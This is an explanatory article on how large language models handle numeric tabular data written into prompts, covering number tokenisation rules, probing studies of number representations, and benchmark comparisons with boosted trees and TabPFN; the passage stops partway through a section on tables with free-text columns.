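# Why writing numeric data into text prompts hurts large language models, and how soft prompts compare

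## What happens to a table row when it is put into a prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Much of the data people want predictions from is numeric, such as hospital tables of test results, bank tables of loan applicants, and sensor readings taken every second. To use a language model on such data, people usually write the numbers out in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. A less common method turns the numbers into vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers) and puts these directly into the network. Models that receive tables as text often predict worse than simple statistical methods, and many researchers blame the conversion to text.

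*TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models as classifiers of table rows, used a dataset of 768 patients. One row from it can illustrate both methods. The patient is 30 years old, with a diastolic blood pressure of 64 mmHg, a plasma glucose of 122 mg/dl two hours into a glucose tolerance test, a body mass index of 35.1, and 0.692 on the "diabetes pedigree function", a score for family history of diabetes. (The row's three other columns are omitted here.) Each of these five values is a numeric feature, a measured quantity that describes an example, and the list of all five is the row's feature array. The label, the thing to predict, is whether the patient has diabetes.

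### Why ask a language model?

Statisticians can already do this job with logistic regression, which multiplies each column by a learned weight and adds up the results, or with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small if-then rules. Both methods take the numbers in as numbers, but they need labelled rows to learn from and ignore the column names. Renaming "glucose" to "column 3" would not change their predictions. A language model has been trained on text that discusses glucose, body weight and diabetes at length, and the column names connect the row to what the model learned from that text.

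This matters most where labels are scarce. Hegselmann and colleagues give the example of roughly 10,000 rare diseases, each with too few patients for a large training set. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual options for a team in that position: collect more examples, encode expert knowledge by hand or accept worse predictions. A language model might let the team avoid all three. It can also read free-text columns, such as clinical notes, alongside the numeric ones.

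Some users also want the answer in words. *Beyond Tokenization* (Wu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers question answering over time series, where one model has to classify a recording, forecast its next values or judge whether a statement about it is true, always by producing text. In one example, the model has to answer whether a recording of someone's gait shows the freezing episodes that can interrupt walking, and logistic regression cannot take such a question as input.

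### From spreadsheet to string

Serialisation means writing structured data out as a string of text. In CSV (comma-separated values, the plain format in which spreadsheets export tables) the patient's row looks like this:

```
age,diastolic_bp,glucose,bmi,pedigree,diabetes
30,64,122,35.1,0.692,?
```

Hegselmann and colleagues also built sentences from a fixed template. With only the five features and slightly shortened names, the template produces: "The age is 30. The diastolic blood pressure is 64. The plasma glucose is 122. The body mass index is 35.1. The diabetes pedigree function is 0.692." The question "Does this patient have diabetes? Yes or no?" follows the data.

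Both versions contain the same numbers but link them to their meanings differently. In the CSV version, each column name appears once, at the top, which in a long table may be thousands of words above the row, and only the count of commas ties 122 to glucose. The sentences repeat the name beside each value, which makes them several times longer. Other formats fall somewhere between these two. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists HTML, Markdown, LaTeX, JSON and key-value pairs, and says serialisation is popular mostly because it is convenient, since it works with standard models and many tables already exist in one of these formats.

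The amount of data put into a single prompt varies widely. The main model in *TabLLM* could take about 400 words, so Hegselmann and colleagues used public datasets with at most 30 columns and serialised one row at a time. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) puts all the labelled rows and all the rows to classify into one message as CSV, and the model has to return a prediction for each row to classify.

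Practitioners also reformat numbers before writing them into the prompt. *VRLLM* (2026) turns every numeric feature into an integer. It converts values that were originally whole numbers back to whole numbers, and it rounds the rest to six decimal places and scales them up. Under that rule, the patient's pedigree score of 0.692 would presumably enter the prompt as 692000. A single row of real data in *VRLLM* takes 600 to 1,300 tokens (the units into which a model's input text is divided).

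### From string to answer

A program called a tokeniser cuts the string into tokens. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a token as a word or part of a word. The tokeniser usually keeps common English words whole but splits rarer words and many numbers into pieces, using rules that differ between models. Each token has a numbered entry in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more, and the network receives the list of these entry numbers.

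The network then looks up each token in a large matrix that has one row for each vocabulary entry. The token's row is its embedding, a vector whose values are learned in training. The vector's length, *d*, was 512 in the original transformer, the design on which current language models are based, and is in the thousands in many of today's models. If the tokeniser keeps "122" in one piece, the network fetches a vector for it just as it does for the word "glucose". The lookup doesn't use the fact that 122 is one more than 121. Any similarity between the vectors for neighbouring numbers comes from training.

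After the lookup the network adds information about the order of the tokens and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. The part of each layer that matters most here is attention, which moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, reduce it to a weighted sum. For the token at position *i* the output is

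```
a_i = α_i1·v_1 + α_i2·v_2 + … + α_ii·v_i
```

where *v_j* is a vector computed from position *j*, and the weight *α_ij* sets how much position *j* contributes. To get the weights, the network compares a "query" vector from position *i* with a "key" vector from each position up to and including *i*: it multiplies the two element by element, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. A function named softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Later positions contribute nothing. By the end of the patient's prompt, then, the vector at the last position can draw on "glucose", on "122" and on everything else in the row, provided that the weights at some layer bring them together.

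The last step converts that final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Only "Yes" and "No" matter for the patient. Suppose they get 0.30 and 0.20, and the other 0.50 is spread over tokens that would not answer the question. The method in *TabLLM* rescales the two to add up to 1, so the predicted chance of diabetes is 0.6. Grushina and colleagues call this forward scoring, as opposed to generation, where the model writes an answer one token at a time and a separate program extracts the label from it. Generation can also produce numbers, as in LLMTime, a forecasting method that *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) takes as its clearest example of serialisation. The past values go in as strings of digits, the model continues the string, and software converts the new digits into a forecast.

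### With examples and without

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They differ from attention weights, which the network computes afresh for each prompt. A language model first gets its weights from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then usually continue with instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses. An instruction-tuned model therefore tends to answer the question about the patient, while a model that has only been pretrained might continue the prompt with a second question.

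If the prompt holds only the patient's row and the question, the prediction is zero-shot. The model gets no labelled examples, so it has to rely on earlier training to connect a glucose reading of 122 to diabetes. A user can instead put other patients' rows before this one, each with its correct label. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning, because the model's performance on the task can improve without any change to its weights. The examples affect only the computation for that prompt.

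Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the task. In this literature, "few-shot" can refer to either. Hegselmann and colleagues use it to mean that they fine-tuned the model on a few labelled rows, whereas Grushina and colleagues mean that they put the rows in the prompt. A frozen model's weights stay fixed while something attached to it is trained.

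### The second way in

After the embedding lookup, the network handles only vectors of length *d*, and attention works on any such vector, whatever its origin. An engineer can therefore place a continuous vector directly in the input sequence, without a vocabulary lookup. In *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys*, Xu, Peshin and colleagues (2026) call such vectors soft tokens. If the prompt text supplies *L* token embeddings and the data supplies *N* soft tokens, the network processes a sequence of *L* + *N* vectors.

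```
Text route:    row → string → tokens → lookup in vocabulary → vectors ┐


├→ attention layers → next token
Vector route:  row → encoder → projector → vectors ───────────────────┘
```

The vector route usually uses two small components, an encoder that turns the data into a vector and a projector that maps that vector to the size and space of the token embeddings. In Wu and colleagues' system, the encoder is a single linear layer that handles each reading separately, so a series of five readings becomes five soft tokens. The question is still given as text. Both components have to learn their mapping from examples, so this route takes more work to set up than typing a prompt.

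Xu and colleagues, who work on recommender systems at Meta, want to give the language model embedding vectors as well as plain numbers such as prices. An embedding vector is a list of numbers that another model has computed to represent an item such as a product or a user. (A token embedding is a vector too, but the language model looks it up in its own matrix.) A price is short enough to write into a prompt, but an embedding vector may have hundreds of entries, each a long decimal with no name or unit.

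AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* documents a setting in vLLM, a commonly used program for running language models, that accepts a block of ready-made vectors in place of token numbers. This setting doesn't help someone who can reach a model only through a text interface, as is common with commercial models whose weights are secret.

### The claim, in three parts

Wu and colleagues devote a few paragraphs to their case against writing numbers out as text. They make three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

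The first is that writing numbers as text loses something. Wu and colleagues argue that tokenisers group digits by how often they occur together in text, not by place value, so the model gets no stable signal that two numbers are close in size. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that putting features into words can obscure scale and fine differences. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), a paper about models that receive both sensor readings and users' statements, suggests that the meaning of a reading such as 0.2801 may be lost before the model begins to process it. The string "0.692" still preserves the number exactly. Any loss would happen when the string is split into tokens and a vector is looked up for each one, and it would make it harder to tell that 0.692 is close to 0.7.

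The second, much stronger claim is that this loss explains the poor predictions. It may not, because later layers might repair a poor representation, or a model might represent every number perfectly well and still fail to combine five columns into one judgement. Garnelo and Czarnecki list numeric tokenisation as one of five explanations they trace to "practitioner folklore". They derive from it the testable prediction that rounding the numbers should help if long strings of digits are the problem.

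The third claim is that soft tokens avoid the problem. This is plausible for the input alone, because a linear layer maps 122 and 123 to nearby vectors more or less by construction. But a network that learned from token embeddings may not make good use of such vectors. Soft tokens are also hard to compare fairly with plain prompts. The encoder and projector are trained on examples, while a plain prompt involves no such training, so a soft-token system may perform better because of its training rather than its vectors. Wu and colleagues' system also still uses text. It rescales each series before encoding it, which removes the original magnitudes, and then gives the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and median as digits in the prompt.

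## How do tokenisers split numbers?

Wu and colleagues object that tokenisers group digits by how often they occur together in text. This describes GPT-2 well but most current models badly, because developers have since added a rule, simple enough to apply by hand, that splits numbers before frequency has any effect.

### Byte-pair encoding and the rule before it

Most large language models tokenise text with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, which for numbers are the ten digits. It finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a large sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. If "1" and "9" often appear side by side, "19" becomes a token, and "19" and "45" may later join to make "1945". The tokeniser then applies the same merges, in the same order, to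 new text.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had no separate rule for splitting numbers. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, an article on number tokenisation, explains that common numbers, such as 1 to 100 and well-known years, were likely to get their own tokens, while rarer ones were split into several. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, counts 819 integers from 0 to 999 that are single tokens in GPT-2; the other 181 take two or more. GPT-2 could therefore represent one glucose reading as a single token and another, one unit away, as two.

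Before any merging, a tokeniser cuts the text into segments with a fixed pattern, and it then merges only within those segments. GPT-2's pattern keeps a run of digits of any length in one segment. Later developers changed this part of the pattern, and the source code of *tiktoken 3.5.1* on docs.rs, a reimplementation of OpenAI's tokeniser that also covers other companies' models, contains the two main versions. One, `\p{N}{1,3}`, takes up to three digits at a time, starting from the left, and the other, `\p{N}`, takes a single digit.

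Under the one-digit rule, the vocabulary needs only ten number tokens. Under the three-digit rule, it can have a token for every possible group of one to three digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that this is the case for OpenAI's open-weight models and the newer Llama models. If groups with leading zeros such as "073" are included, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 such tokens.

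### Which models use which rule

The docs.rs code applies the three-digit rule to GPT-4, GPT-4o, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, Llama 3, and DeepSeek V3 and R1, and the one-digit rule to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) adds OLMo 2 to the models with multi-digit tokens, and Gemma 2 and Mistral to those that split every digit. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2 used single digits, but their successors switched to groups of three.

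Any one list can be wrong, as Mistral's case shows. The docs.rs code gives Mistral the three-digit pattern, as did a tokeniser file on Hugging Face. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* calls that pattern wrong and gives the official one, which matches one digit at a time.

Both conventions are still in use. mlx.void.app's *Tokenization* shows Qwen3.5 splitting 1,000,000 into separate digits, with no token for "000". The evidence for OpenAI's models is indirect. GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, according to *Reverse Engineering the GPT-5 Tokenizer*. Willison (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models gave identical token counts on all 31 sample texts. So GPT-6 very probably still groups digits in threes, although OpenAI had not confirmed this when Willison wrote.

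Anthropic's rule is harder to establish because, as of 2024, the company had published none of its tokenisers. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) listed Claude 3 among the models with three-digit tokens, but Anthropic changed its tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Sending a long run of digits to Anthropic's token-counting service and checking the total could help identify the current rule.

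Researchers seldom report how the models they test split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numeric reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found 11 that mention it. Another 83 compare models across the two conventions without saying so.

### Some numbers, split both ways

The table applies both rules to one long number, 2718281.828459045, and to two pairs of shorter ones, with a space at each cut.

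| Number | One digit per token | Tokens | Up to three digits | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2718281.828459045 | 2 7 1 8 2 8 1 . 8 2 8 4 5 9 0 4 5 | 17 | 271 828 1 . 828 459 045 | 7 |
| 9.9 | 9 . 9 | 3 | 9 . 9 | 3 |
| 9.11 | 9 . 1 1 | 4 | 9 . 11 | 3 |
| 0.731 | 0 . 7 3 1 | 5 | 0 . 731 | 3 |
| 0.0731 | 0 . 0 7 3 1 | 6 | 0 . 073 1 | 4 |

Under the three-digit rule, the token "828" occurs twice in the long number. It contributes 8,280 to the value before the decimal point and 0.828 after it. The network looks up the same vector for both and has to infer the factor of 10,000 between them from the surrounding tokens.

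Many models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The three-digit split makes this mistake plausible because it leaves "9" to compare with "11" after the decimal point. Under the one-digit rule, the first digits after the point are 9 and 1, and comparing them gives the right answer. Tokenisation may not be the only cause, since 9.11 does come after 9.9 in dates and software versions, and training text is full of both. Users can remove the mismatch in length by printing every number with the same number of decimals, so that 9.90 and 9.11 leave "90" to compare with "11".

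Splitting digits into groups of three can give similar numbers different tokens. The number 0.731 is ten times 0.0731, and both contain the digits 7, 3 and 1, but the tokens after the decimal point are "731" in the first and "073" and "1" in the second. A tokeniser that gives each digit its own token produces "7", "3" and "1" for both, with an extra "0" before them in 0.0731.

### Where the grouping starts

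A three-digit tokeniser that starts from the left makes a group's place value depend on how many digits follow it. If an integer falls into groups *g*₁, *g*₂, … *g*ₖ, and *r*ⱼ is the number of digits to the right of group *j*, its value is

```
g_1·10^(r_1) + g_2·10^(r_2) + … + g_k·10^(r_k)

from the left:   2718281 = 271·10^4 + 828·10^1 + 1·10^0
from the right:  2718281 =   2·10^6 + 718·10^3 + 281·10^0
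```

Grouping from the right always gives exponents of 0, 3, 6 and so on, like the commas in 2,718,281. Grouping from the left gives exponents that change with the length of the number, as happens if the patient's glucose reading of 122 grows by a factor of ten at a time:

```
value     from the left    from the right
122       122              122
1220      122 0            1 220
12200     122 00           12 200
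122000    122 000          122 000
```

All four numbers in the middle column begin with the same token, "122". When the network computes its vector for that token, it cannot use the later digits, which determine whether the number is 122 or 122,000. It can only compute the full value once it reaches the number's last token. The same limit applies when numbers are split into single digits or grouped from right to left, where an opening "1" may belong to 1,220 or 1,220,000.

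Direction matters most in sums. Hugging Face's example is 3789 + 8791 = 12580:

```
from the left:    378 9  +  879 1  =  125 80
from the right:   3 789  +  8 791  =  12 580
```

If a tokeniser splits 3789 and 8791 into three-digit groups from the right, the model can add 789 and 791 to get 1,580, write 580 and carry 1 to the 3 and the 8. If it splits them from the left, the final "80" of the answer, 12580, depends on the 9 and the 1 and also on the last digits of 378 and 879. Hugging Face switched Llama 3 8B, which was trained on left-to-right groups, to right-to-left groups without retraining it, and its average accuracy on addition rose from 0.699 to 0.791. The switch made no significant difference to subtraction, multiplication or division.

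A user with only a text interface can get the same grouping by writing numbers with thousands separators, because the tokeniser splits at each comma. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, cites gains of up to 20% in integer arithmetic from this method. It is poorly suited to CSV prompts, where commas already separate the columns.

Digits after the decimal point don't need this fix, because they should be grouped from the left. The first group of three always gives thousandths, and only a short last group causes problems. Chetverina proposes padding that group with zeros and marking each group with its magnitude, so that 100400 becomes "100k 400", but reports no experiments.

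### Counting the tokens

The values in the patient's CSV row, with the commas between them, come to 13 tokens under one rule and 20 under the other:

```
up to three digits:  30 , 64 , 122 , 35 . 1 , 0 . 692
one digit:           3 0 , 6 4 , 1 2 2 , 3 5 . 1 , 0 . 6 9 2
```

The format makes a bigger difference. Zai and Klampanos (2026) explain in *Peek2* that tokenisers like Llama 3's join a space to the word or punctuation mark after it, but not to a number. The space in " 30" therefore takes a separate token. The sentence version of the row has 22 words, five full stops and five spaces before numbers. Even if every word is a single token, the sentence takes at least 41 tokens with three-digit groups and 48 with single digits.

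An embedding vector takes far more tokens. Suppose it has 768 entries between −1 and 1, printed to four decimals. An entry such as 0.0731 takes four tokens if the tokeniser groups digits in threes, or six if it splits them into single digits, so the digits and decimal points alone take 3,072 or 4,608 tokens. The comma and space between each pair of entries add two more. A minus sign adds none because it merges with the space before it. The total is about 4,600 tokens with three-digit groups and 6,140 with single digits. Nearly 300 labelled rows like the patient's would fit in the smaller total.

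### Lost, scattered or unordered

Chetverina writes that numbers lose their positional and magnitude information when they are split. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) classes the 9.11 error as a tokenisation artefact. Such statements tend to conflate three different complaints.

Tokenisers don't lose information when they split a number, because the original number can be recovered from the tokens. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) describes the byte-level BPE in Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 as a lossless encoding, and joining "0", "." and "692" gives exactly 0.692. Information is lost earlier, when someone rounds the data or cuts off a prompt that is too long. Printing an embedding vector to four decimals loses a little information. If the vector has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.036, and rounding changes it by at most 0.00005, or 0.14%.

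Information is *scattered* if the network has to reassemble it from several tokens. The formula above gives the amount of reassembly needed. For example, a model with single-digit tokens has to combine three vectors to represent 122, while Llama 3 represents it with one.

Number tokens are *unordered*, meaning that the lookup takes no account of size or distance. Dutulescu and colleagues ask how often the token "153" would have to appear in training before a model could tell how it differs from "154". This is much more of a concern for a vocabulary with 1,110 number tokens, many of them rare, than for one with ten digits, each of which appears in training billions of times. Single-digit tokenisation therefore leaves a model less to learn about order than three-digit grouping does, but it spreads a value over more tokens.

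### What training puts back

Researchers use probes to check how much structure the vectors acquire in training. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity, such as a number's value, from a network's internal vectors. If it works on numbers outside its own training data, the vectors must contain the quantity in some regular form.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, probed the token embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, all of which have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. They held out a twentieth of the numbers at a time and tested the probe on those. It identified the held-out integers with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model. The same probe scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order.

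Earlier probes did worse because they looked for a straight line from small numbers to large ones. Kadlčík and colleagues instead use a pattern of waves with different periods. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 2, 12 and 122, so it gives the last digit, and several waves together identify a single number. *Convergent Evolution* reports a consistent result for GPT-2. A probe can read the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly from the number embeddings, but mostly does no better than chance for 3, 7 and 9. With this encoding, 122 can resemble 132 on one wave and 123 on another. Dutulescu and colleagues can therefore be right that similar vectors don't reliably mean similar values, even though a probe can recover the exact value.

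These embeddings also affect what the model computes. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues nudged those four vectors towards the general pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, though they call the scale of this test anecdotal. OLMo 2 32B is an exception to the pattern. Its embeddings have no clear waves, yet it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong.

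Splitting even seemed to help in one experiment in *Convergent Evolution*, where the task was adding six-digit numbers. A model whose tokeniser split them into groups of three digits learned the wave pattern, while a model with a single token for most six-digit numbers learned none of it, presumably because there were so many tokens that each appeared too rarely.

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) ran a similar test on values split across several tokens. They read the network's internal vector at a number's last token, where all its digits are available. In Mistral-7B, which gives each digit its own token, a linear probe recovered the number with a median error of about 2.3% on artificial sentences, so the layers do reassemble the value. On text from scientific papers, the median error was 19%. With that error, half of the estimates for a reading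 of 122 would fall between 99 and 145.

A single linear probe may understate what the vectors contain. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) studied Gemma, which also splits numbers into single digits. Linear probes did poorly, but more flexible ones recovered the model's answers from the deeper layers.

A model may not use a value even when its internal vectors contain it. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to pick the larger of two numbers, one in scientific notation and one in ordinary digits, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe on the internal vectors picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the models' written answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time, and guessing gives 50%. The models made no mistakes when both numbers had the same notation, and fine-tuning on the mixed comparisons raised average accuracy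 from 57% to 92%. These failures occur after tokenisation, when the model turns a stored value into an answer.

### Measured effects on accuracy

How a tokeniser splits numbers affects how well a model calculates. Baeumel and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on only three-digit addition. Networks with single-digit tokens reached an accuracy of 1.000, while those with one token per number reached 0.853. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to how the model has to write its answer rather than to how it receives the question.

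Hugging Face found the same ranking in general language models of about 1.45 billion parameters that were nearly identical apart from their tokenisers. On arithmetic with three-digit numbers, single-digit tokens scored 0.26, groups of three from the right scored 0.11, and groups of three from the left scored 0.07. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) also ranks single digits above three-digit groups, although single digits use the most tokens.

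The advantage is harder to get for a whole language model. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* (ICML 2026) tested controlled digit grouping, special number encodings and models that work on raw bytes. None of them beat standard BPE when judged on both general language ability and arithmetic.

Nearly all of these tasks also require the model to write a number. The diabetes question needs only "Yes" or "No". Baeumel and colleagues found that the gap arises mainly in writing the answer. If so, single-digit tokens may do little to improve this kind of prediction.

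## How well do prompted models predict from numeric tables?

To predict diabetes from a table, a model only has to score patients who have the disease above patients who don't, which takes no exact arithmetic. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, reaches about 0.84 when trained on the diabetes dataset's full training set.

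By this measure, language models do fairly well with almost no labeled examples but fall behind once there are a few dozen. Much of their initial advantage comes from the words in a table rather than its numbers.

### The first comparison with boosted trees

Hegselmann and colleagues tested T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on many kinds of written instruction. They used nine public datasets with 4 to 20 columns each. With no labelled rows they simply prompted T0, and with some they fine-tuned it. They compared it with seven other methods, including logistic regression, XGBoost and several neural networks. The strongest of the seven was TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, which means that it was pretrained on many tables and takes a new one as numbers. Averaging the scores of T0, XGBoost and TabPFN over the nine datasets gives:

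| Labelled rows | T0 | XGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| all | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

XGBoost matches T0 at 32 labelled rows, and TabPFN matches it by 16. Hegselmann and colleagues describe the result more favourably to T0, writing that it matched or beat the tree methods up to 256 rows on all but two datasets. But their scores for a third dataset, on bank marketing, don't fit that description, since XGBoost scores 0.83 and T0 scores 0.69 at 64 rows.

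T0 also did better on a table with many words than on the numeric tables, which the averages don't show. The Income dataset, used to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000, is full of words such as "Masters" and "Farming-fishing". T0 scored 0.84 on it with no labels, and XGBoost needed 128 labelled rows to match that. On the four datasets that Hegselmann and colleagues class as numeric, T0's zero-shot scores were 0.60, 0.61, 0.61 and, for diabetes, 0.68. XGBoost beat the diabetes score with 16 labelled patients.

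### Did T0 use the numbers?

A model could score 0.68 from the column names alone while ignoring the values, so Hegselmann and colleagues scrambled the names and the values in separate versions of the prompt. In one version, they gave every column a wrong name and kept it the same in every row, so a glucose reading might always be labelled as an age. In another, they kept the names and swapped the values. They divided each numeric column's range into ten equal bins and exchanged the bins, so a glucose of 122 would always appear as a reading from another part of the range.

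Wrong names and swapped values both hurt T0's zero-shot predictions, and swapped values hurt more. The predictions therefore depended on the size of the numbers and not just on the names beside them. These effects shrank as Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned the model on more rows. Wrong names made a difference only up to about 16 rows. By 256 rows, the scrambled formats performed nearly as well as the best one, because a fine-tuned model can learn what consistently swapped names and values stand for.

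They also fitted a logistic regression to T0's zero-shot answers on the Income dataset to see which columns influenced them. Capital gain, a numeric column, had the largest weight. It ranked second in a logistic regression trained on the real labels.

### TabLens

T0 is an old model. The broadest recent test is TabLens, a benchmark by Grushina and colleagues with 91 tables: 24 established public datasets, 8 that appeared after October 2024, 24 that language models made up, and 35 that random neural networks generated. All the tasks have two classes. The models are GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3, none of them a frontier model, and the labelled rows go into the prompt, with no fine-tuning. These are average AUCs on the 24 established datasets:

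| Labelled rows | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o-mini | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.635 | 0.733 | 0.725 | – |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.754 | 0.763 | 0.696 |
| 8 | 0.666 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| 32 | 0.696 | 0.792 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| 64 | 0.708 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.845 |

With no labelled rows, Qwen3-14B predicts about as well as TabPFN does with 8 to 16. When both get the same labelled rows, TabPFN overtakes Qwen3-14B between 16 and 32 rows. After that, TabPFN keeps improving but the language models barely do. GLM-4.7-Flash gets worse, falling from 0.748 at 16 rows to 0.723 at 64.

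Differences of a few hundredths mean little here, because scores vary a lot across datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the paper's averages differ slightly between tables. In another table, Qwen3-14B's zero-shot average on the same 24 datasets is 0.699 and TabPFN's 16-row average is 0.736.

A scoring rule makes the weaker results look better than they are. Grushina and colleagues replace any AUC below 0.5 with its mirror image, so 0.4 becomes 0.6, reasoning that a user could reverse the model's answers. But a user with no labels can't know when to reverse them. With 300 test rows split evenly between the classes, random guessing would average about 0.53 under this rule. The paper also tests whether zero-shot scores exceed 0.5. If that test uses the flipped scores, the rule undermines it, because flipped scores can't fall below 0.5.

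### Knowledge or memory?

Public datasets appear in textbooks and code repositories, so a model may have seen the answers during training. Grushina and colleagues hid 50 random cells in 100 rows of a table and asked the model to fill them in. On the census data used for the Income task, GPT-4o-mini filled in 53% correctly, compared with 38.5% for guesses based on how common each value is. This makes T0's 0.84 on Income harder to interpret, though T0 is a different model. On the diabetes data, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Qwen3-14B beat the guesses.

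The language models scored lower on the eight newer datasets than on the established ones, but so did TabPFN, which could not have memorised either group. The newer datasets are therefore probably harder. Memorisation remains a concern for other models, as Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised several standard datasets almost completely.

Two of the newer datasets show how much a zero-shot score depends on the subject. Both consist mostly of numbers and have five or six columns. One asks whether a star is a giant or a dwarf, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.995 with no examples. The other asks whether an industrial machine is about to fail, and the same model scored 0.545. Astronomy textbooks explain how brightness and colour separate giants from dwarfs, whereas no textbook covers that particular machine. (The star data resemble the Hipparcos catalogue of 1997, so a recent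 release date doesn't fully rule out memory.)

### Take the names away

If zero-shot success depends on what a model has read, removing the words should destroy it. Grushina and colleagues replaced the column names with placeholders such as x₁ and removed the description of the task, separately and together:

| Zero-shot AUC, 24 datasets | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
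| Neither | 0.606 | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.625 |
| Column names only | 0.653 | 0.637 | 0.678 | 0.682 |
| Description only | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.660 | 0.641 |
| Both | 0.640 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.728 |

Without the names or the description, the two larger Qwen3 models lose about 60% of their advantage over guessing, GPT-4o-mini loses a little under half, and Qwen3-1.7B loses about a quarter. The names help every model more than the description does, and Qwen3-1.7B does slightly worse when it gets both.

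Labelled rows can replace most of the information in the names and description. With 64 labelled rows in the prompt, removing that information lowers Qwen3-14B's score by only 0.026, to about 0.775. The model therefore learned a good deal from the rows themselves, although many of these tables still contain words as values.

The 35 tables from random neural networks contain only numbers. Grushina and colleagues drew the inputs at random and used a network to assign each label, so a model can't draw on anything it has read. On the simplest tables, with five columns and a linear rule, Qwen3-14B scored 0.748 with 16 examples. It scored only 0.579 on tables with ten columns and one hidden layer in the network, and from that level upwards extra examples didn't improve its score significantly. The number of columns and the complexity of the rule increase together in this test, and TabPFN's scores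 fall too, so the test can't isolate what goes wrong for language models.

Based on these tables, the paper recommends zero-shot prompting for data with an intrinsic dimensionality below about 9, meaning that fewer than about nine independent quantities would describe the rows. This advice has weak support. With no examples and no meaningful names, nothing in the prompt indicates which rows belong to which class, so a fair score would average 0.5. Yet Qwen3-14B scored 0.602 on the simplest tables, probably because of the flipping rule. A model that gives higher scores to rows with larger numbers will partly agree or partly disagree with a random linear rule, and flipping counts both as skill.

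### When the prompt gives the rule

The 24 made-up tables instead test whether a model can apply knowledge to numbers when given that knowledge. A language model wrote three rules for each table, and a row is positive if at least one holds. One of the diabetes rules is "If Glucose > 120 AND BMI > 30, then Diabetes = 1". The patient with a glucose of 122 and a body mass index of 35.1 would satisfy it.

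Following the rules exactly would give a score of 1. Given the rules and a description of the task, but no examples, Qwen3-14B scored 0.862 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.779. With the description alone, they scored 0.665 and 0.734, and with the rules alone, 0.645 and 0.653. So the models get some rows wrong even when the prompt supplies the thresholds, and a lack of knowledge about diabetes can't explain those errors. The models might be misreading the numbers or failing to combine several conditions into a one-token answer.

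### Tables that also contain text

Grushina and colleagues add eight datasets in which some columns hold free text, such as job advertisements, product reviews and abstracts of medical papers. They tested each table whole, with only its text, and with only its other columns. CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, had 32 labels and the others had the numbers shown:

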